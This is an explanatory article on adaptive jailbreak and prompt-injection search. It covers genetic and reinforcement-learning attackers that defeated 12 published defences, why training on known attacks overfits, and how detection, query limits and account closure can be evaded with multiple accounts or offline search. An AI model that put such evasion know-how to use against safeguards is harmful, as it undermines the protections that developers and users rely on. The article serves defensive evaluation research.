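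Using more tokens in the search didn't reliably improve transfer. LLM-Adaptive used 32 times as many tokens as PAP, but its transfer rate was less than eight percentage points higher. PAP, which doesn't use the target's replies to revise its prompts, also transferred better than PAIR while using less than a fifth as many tokens. The source model's replies help PAIR succeed on that model, but they may be of little use on another.

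The paper also reports a transfer ratio, $\gamma = \eta / \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the success rate on the source model and $\eta$ is the rate on the new model. PAIR's average ratio of 1.34 misleadingly suggests that its prompts worked better on new models than on their sources, because a low success rate on one source inflates the average. In the paper's main results, PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on 37 to 54% for the other three sources. If its prompts had transferred at 28% from every source, the ratio would be 2.0 for Claude and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the others. Dividing PAIR's average transfer rate by its average source rate instead gives about 0.73.

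Xu and colleagues interpret ratios above 1 to mean that prompts built on a safer model often work on a weaker one. This matches the earlier pattern in Rainbow Teaming, but their table averages over all pairs of source and target models, so it doesn't show the effect directly. The three target models are also open and fairly small, so the results don't cover leading commercial models.

*AutoRISE*'s results in 2026 varied widely across held-out targets, which shows that how well an attack transfers still depends strongly on the receiving model in newer systems.

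## What adaptive search shows about safeguards

Researchers who propose a safeguard usually test it against existing attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular safeguard being tested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

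### Twelve defences retested

Only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The search for a working injection follows the same loop as the search for a jailbreak.

For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work. It used GCG only on RPO, because it considers gradient attacks on text unreliable. The team also trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning and used it against RPO and three other defences. This model was given the method section of each defence's paper. It had five tries per session and received the reply and a score after each try.

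Human contestants and a genetic search attacked the remaining eight defences. The search uses MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming's archive, with the length and diversity of the candidates as features. To produce mutations, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts and their results, then writes eight new candidates. A critic model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the cycle repeats for up to 800 queries. MAP-Elites beat a simpler evolutionary algorithm in a few settings, but the team doubts that the choice matters much.

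| Approach | Defences | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | 3 | 95–99% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| A separate filter model | 4 | 71–94% |
| A test hidden from the attacker | 2 | 89% for one of them |

The table gives the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro where the team tried several base models. The second hidden test has no comparable rate, but its target performed the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model.

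These results vary considerably with the base model. The next table gives success rates first for the fixed attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office tasks with tools, and then for the genetic search. MetaSecAlign 70B is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B | Ordinary tasks |
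|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% | 73% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% | 39% |

Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The paper's summary gives the most dramatic result for these two defences, in which the attack success rate rises from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under search. The 1% comes from a model that already had special training. On Gemini, both defences did little even against fixed attacks. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search best. The team expects that a larger search would break it too, but did not run one.

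PIGuard was the most resistant of the four defences that screen text, but Gemini completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Many successful injections look like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them also blocks harmless text.

A defence can also help one model and fail on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases each prompt before the model sees it. The ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The Mistral figure is provisional because it comes from a rule-based judge.

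The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes, and at least one participant broke each challenge. The genetic search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that people also attempted. This compares the combined attempts of hundreds of people with one search run per scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two.

Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, for example, only one in 500 succeeded. The published rate for GPT-5 on another task is 0.0%, with or without a defence. That rate is consistent with the claim that every challenge was beaten, but only if rounding hid a few successes or those successes did not meet the contest's stricter rule, which also required the model to finish the user's own task.

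### Why training on known attacks failed

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train a model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the genetic search reached 96%.

Training can produce such a gap. Suppose, for example, that developers want a chatbot never to discuss fruit, and they train it on 1,000 attempts to make it do so, all set in a kitchen. The chatbot can learn to refuse whenever a kitchen comes up, because that rule fits every training example. It would then score almost perfectly on a test with new kitchen scenes, but it would still answer a user who asked about an orchard.

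In most uses of machine learning, a narrow rule still helps because future inputs resemble past ones. But an attacker looks for inputs on which the rule fails. Nasr and colleagues add that public collections of attacks are very small, so a model can easily overfit to them, and that defences with near-zero attack success rates on these collections are often among the easiest to break.

On a quick inspection, the team noticed no strategy in the genetic search's results that was absent from earlier papers or the internet. The safety-trained models therefore failed against familiar techniques in new wordings and combinations. Training on more examples of the old wordings might not have prevented these failures.

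Research on image classifiers found the same problem a decade earlier, when training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection. Classifiers became meaningfully more robust when developers recalculated the attack against the current model throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack they included. Rainbow Teaming's fine-tuned model similarly resisted held-out prompts better than it resisted a new search.

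OpenAI now trains its automated red-teaming agent, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. It rewards the attacker for causing a failure and the defenders for resisting. This addresses the problem of a fixed training set because the attacks change as the defenders do, but the defenders still learn only from attacks that GPT-Red can find.

### What a failed search proves

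One real attack refutes the claim that a defence cannot be broken, but someone has to check that the attack is real. In a test of StruQ, the attacker model raised its score by repeating a phrase until the target was likely to echo it, which revealed nothing about the defence. The team therefore verified its successful attacks by hand. Even a verified attack does not show how much effort a less expert attacker would need.

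A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, and its value depends on how good the search was. In tests by Limbach and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on only 5% of requests to a model with Circuit Breakers. The trained attacker of Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against the same defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate attack that also reached 100%, after three changes to the attack used in the defence's original evaluation. That attack alters the model's embeddings and so needs white-box access, and the trained attacker's score used the target's probabilities, so neither result shows what a person with an ordinary chat window could do. But a developer who had seen only the 5% result would have greatly overrated the defence.

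Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a failed search should change one's mind. Let *b* be the probability, before the test, that a defence is breakable, and let *s* be the chance that the search finds an attack if one exists. After a failure, the probability that the defence is breakable is

$$\frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)}$$

People had shown that all 29 scenarios were breakable, and the genetic search broke 69% of them, which gives a rough value for *s*. If a developer starts out 90% sure that a new defence is breakable, a failed run of this search lowers that to 74%. A failed run of old prompts that would detect only 5% of breakable defences leaves it at about 90%. A failed search would lower it below 10% only if the search could detect nearly 99% of breakable defences.

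The number of attempts also limits what a tester can conclude. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the same kinds of prompts as the tester.

A search becomes a less useful test once developers design against it, because *s* drops for new defences even if they are no harder to break in other ways. The team therefore asks defenders not to make beating its attacks their goal. It recommends that researchers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try.

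### What a working service can add

The 12 retests measure whether an attack exists, assuming plentiful computation. The team doesn't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics cards can defeat it in 24 hours. The defences faced different benchmarks and attacks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. In the attacks on filters, the search received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service doesn't need to reveal.

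The team also left out designs in which a model commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the chosen injections could not have worked against these designs, but the designs suit only a limited range of tasks. They also offer little help against jailbreaks, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

A company that runs a model can also combine several filters, limit queries, look for repeated probing and close accounts, as OpenAI did to Limbach and colleagues. The adaptive attacks got past combinations of filters too. Limits on queries may not stop the genetic search either, because its median number of queries to a first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

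A simple model shows what detection could achieve. Suppose each query succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failed query the company closes the account with probability *q*. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

The table applies this to two of the measured medians. The median of 14 queries, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, corresponds to a *p* of about 4.8%. The median of 110, from GPT-5 Mini with MELON (one of the hidden tests), corresponds to about 0.63%. Both medians exclude scenarios in which the search failed.

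| Chance of closure after each failure | Success, median of 14 queries | Success, median of 110 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 39% |
| 5% | 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 3% |

Halving *p* improves the defender's odds about as much as doubling *q*, so a more robust model also makes detection more useful. With a 20% chance of closure, the attacker would need about five accounts per success in the first case and 33 in the second. With ten accounts, the success rates in the last row rise to 90% and 27%. Detection therefore protects a service less when new accounts are cheap and easy to open.

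Companies also have to avoid closing the accounts of innocent users. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless query in 10,000 and the first flag closes the account, a user who sends 1,000 harmless queries a month has a 9.5% chance of losing the account that month. Waiting for a third flag reduces this to about one in 6,500, but it gives an attacker the equivalent of three accounts. If each failed query has a 20% chance of being flagged, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the account is closed rises from 20% to 49% in the first case and from 3% to 9% in the second.

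The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which isn't true of real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a model that sorts security alerts. The attacker adds text to an alert, sees only the verdict and tries again. Of the attacks it didn't already dismiss without added text, the model wrongly closed 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Eight independent attempts at 22% would have reached 86%. But a search that learns from its failures has a rising chance of success, so stopping it early helps more than the formula suggests.

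Some detectors examine a series of queries together. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a system that scores each prompt separately until it has linked enough related queries in a session to judge them as a group. Its speed is measured by the number of queries it receives before it acts, which is the relevant unit for adaptive search. However, it periodically clears its records, which could help a slow attacker avoid detection. Xu and colleagues point out that most current jailbreak methods are easier to detect because their prompts are repetitive. A search that rewards variety would presumably leave fewer similarities for a detector that links queries to find.

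Query limits have a similar weakness. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies attackers who copy a model by training another on its answers. It notes that these attackers can get more queries by evading the limit, paying for a higher tier or using several accounts. It also argues that an attacker has no reason to use fewer queries than a legitimate user, who often has to retry a failed request. A company can't set the limit below what its customers need.

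None of these measures can detect a search that an attacker runs on another model before sending the finished prompts to the service. If one in four of these prompts works, and the service has a 5% chance of closing the attacker's account after each failure, the attacker still has an 87% chance of getting a prompt to work before the account is closed.

### What developers reported in 2026

Large developers now run such searches themselves. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The search continues while the model is in use, and staff reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks that others report. In the preview version of that report, OpenAI says the aim of its safeguards is to make malicious use at scale harder. This is a more modest goal than preventing every jailbreak, and account closures and query costs contribute to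 it directly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use some of the practices needed for adaptive evaluation. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker model that supplied no training data. In another test, attackers revise their approach over several turns. They get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. Both evaluate the model without the filters used in deployment.

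The size of the improvement is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, attacker models wrote its fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which lowers those models' scores. If the cybersecurity prompts were written the same way, some of the gain comes from the choice of prompts.

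Two tests of prompt injection also show different amounts of improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of queries and Astra on 0.21%, an eighteenfold drop. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so its test probably resembles the training more closely than Gray Swan's does. The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim, reported by The Hacker News (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a direct prompt-injection benchmark six times less often than GPT-5.5.

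Anthropic also tests with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, its report on Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates for reinforcement-learning attacks with 200 attempts. By June 2026, Anthropic's system card covered adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty.

The same month, outside testers applied four families of automated attack to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). A panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. The project's summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that both models resisted most attacks and that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised their prompts after each reply, so an evaluation with only fixed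 disguises would have missed them.

OpenAI's own search also failed to eliminate jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, the model's system card says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

For Astra, OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks to check that they still fail, and keeps a team on call at all hours to deal with new ones. It also restricts the model's behaviour more tightly for accounts it considers risky, and initially limits the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. This last measure doesn't depend on recognising a jailbreak, because most attackers don't have access to the functions they would want to misuse.
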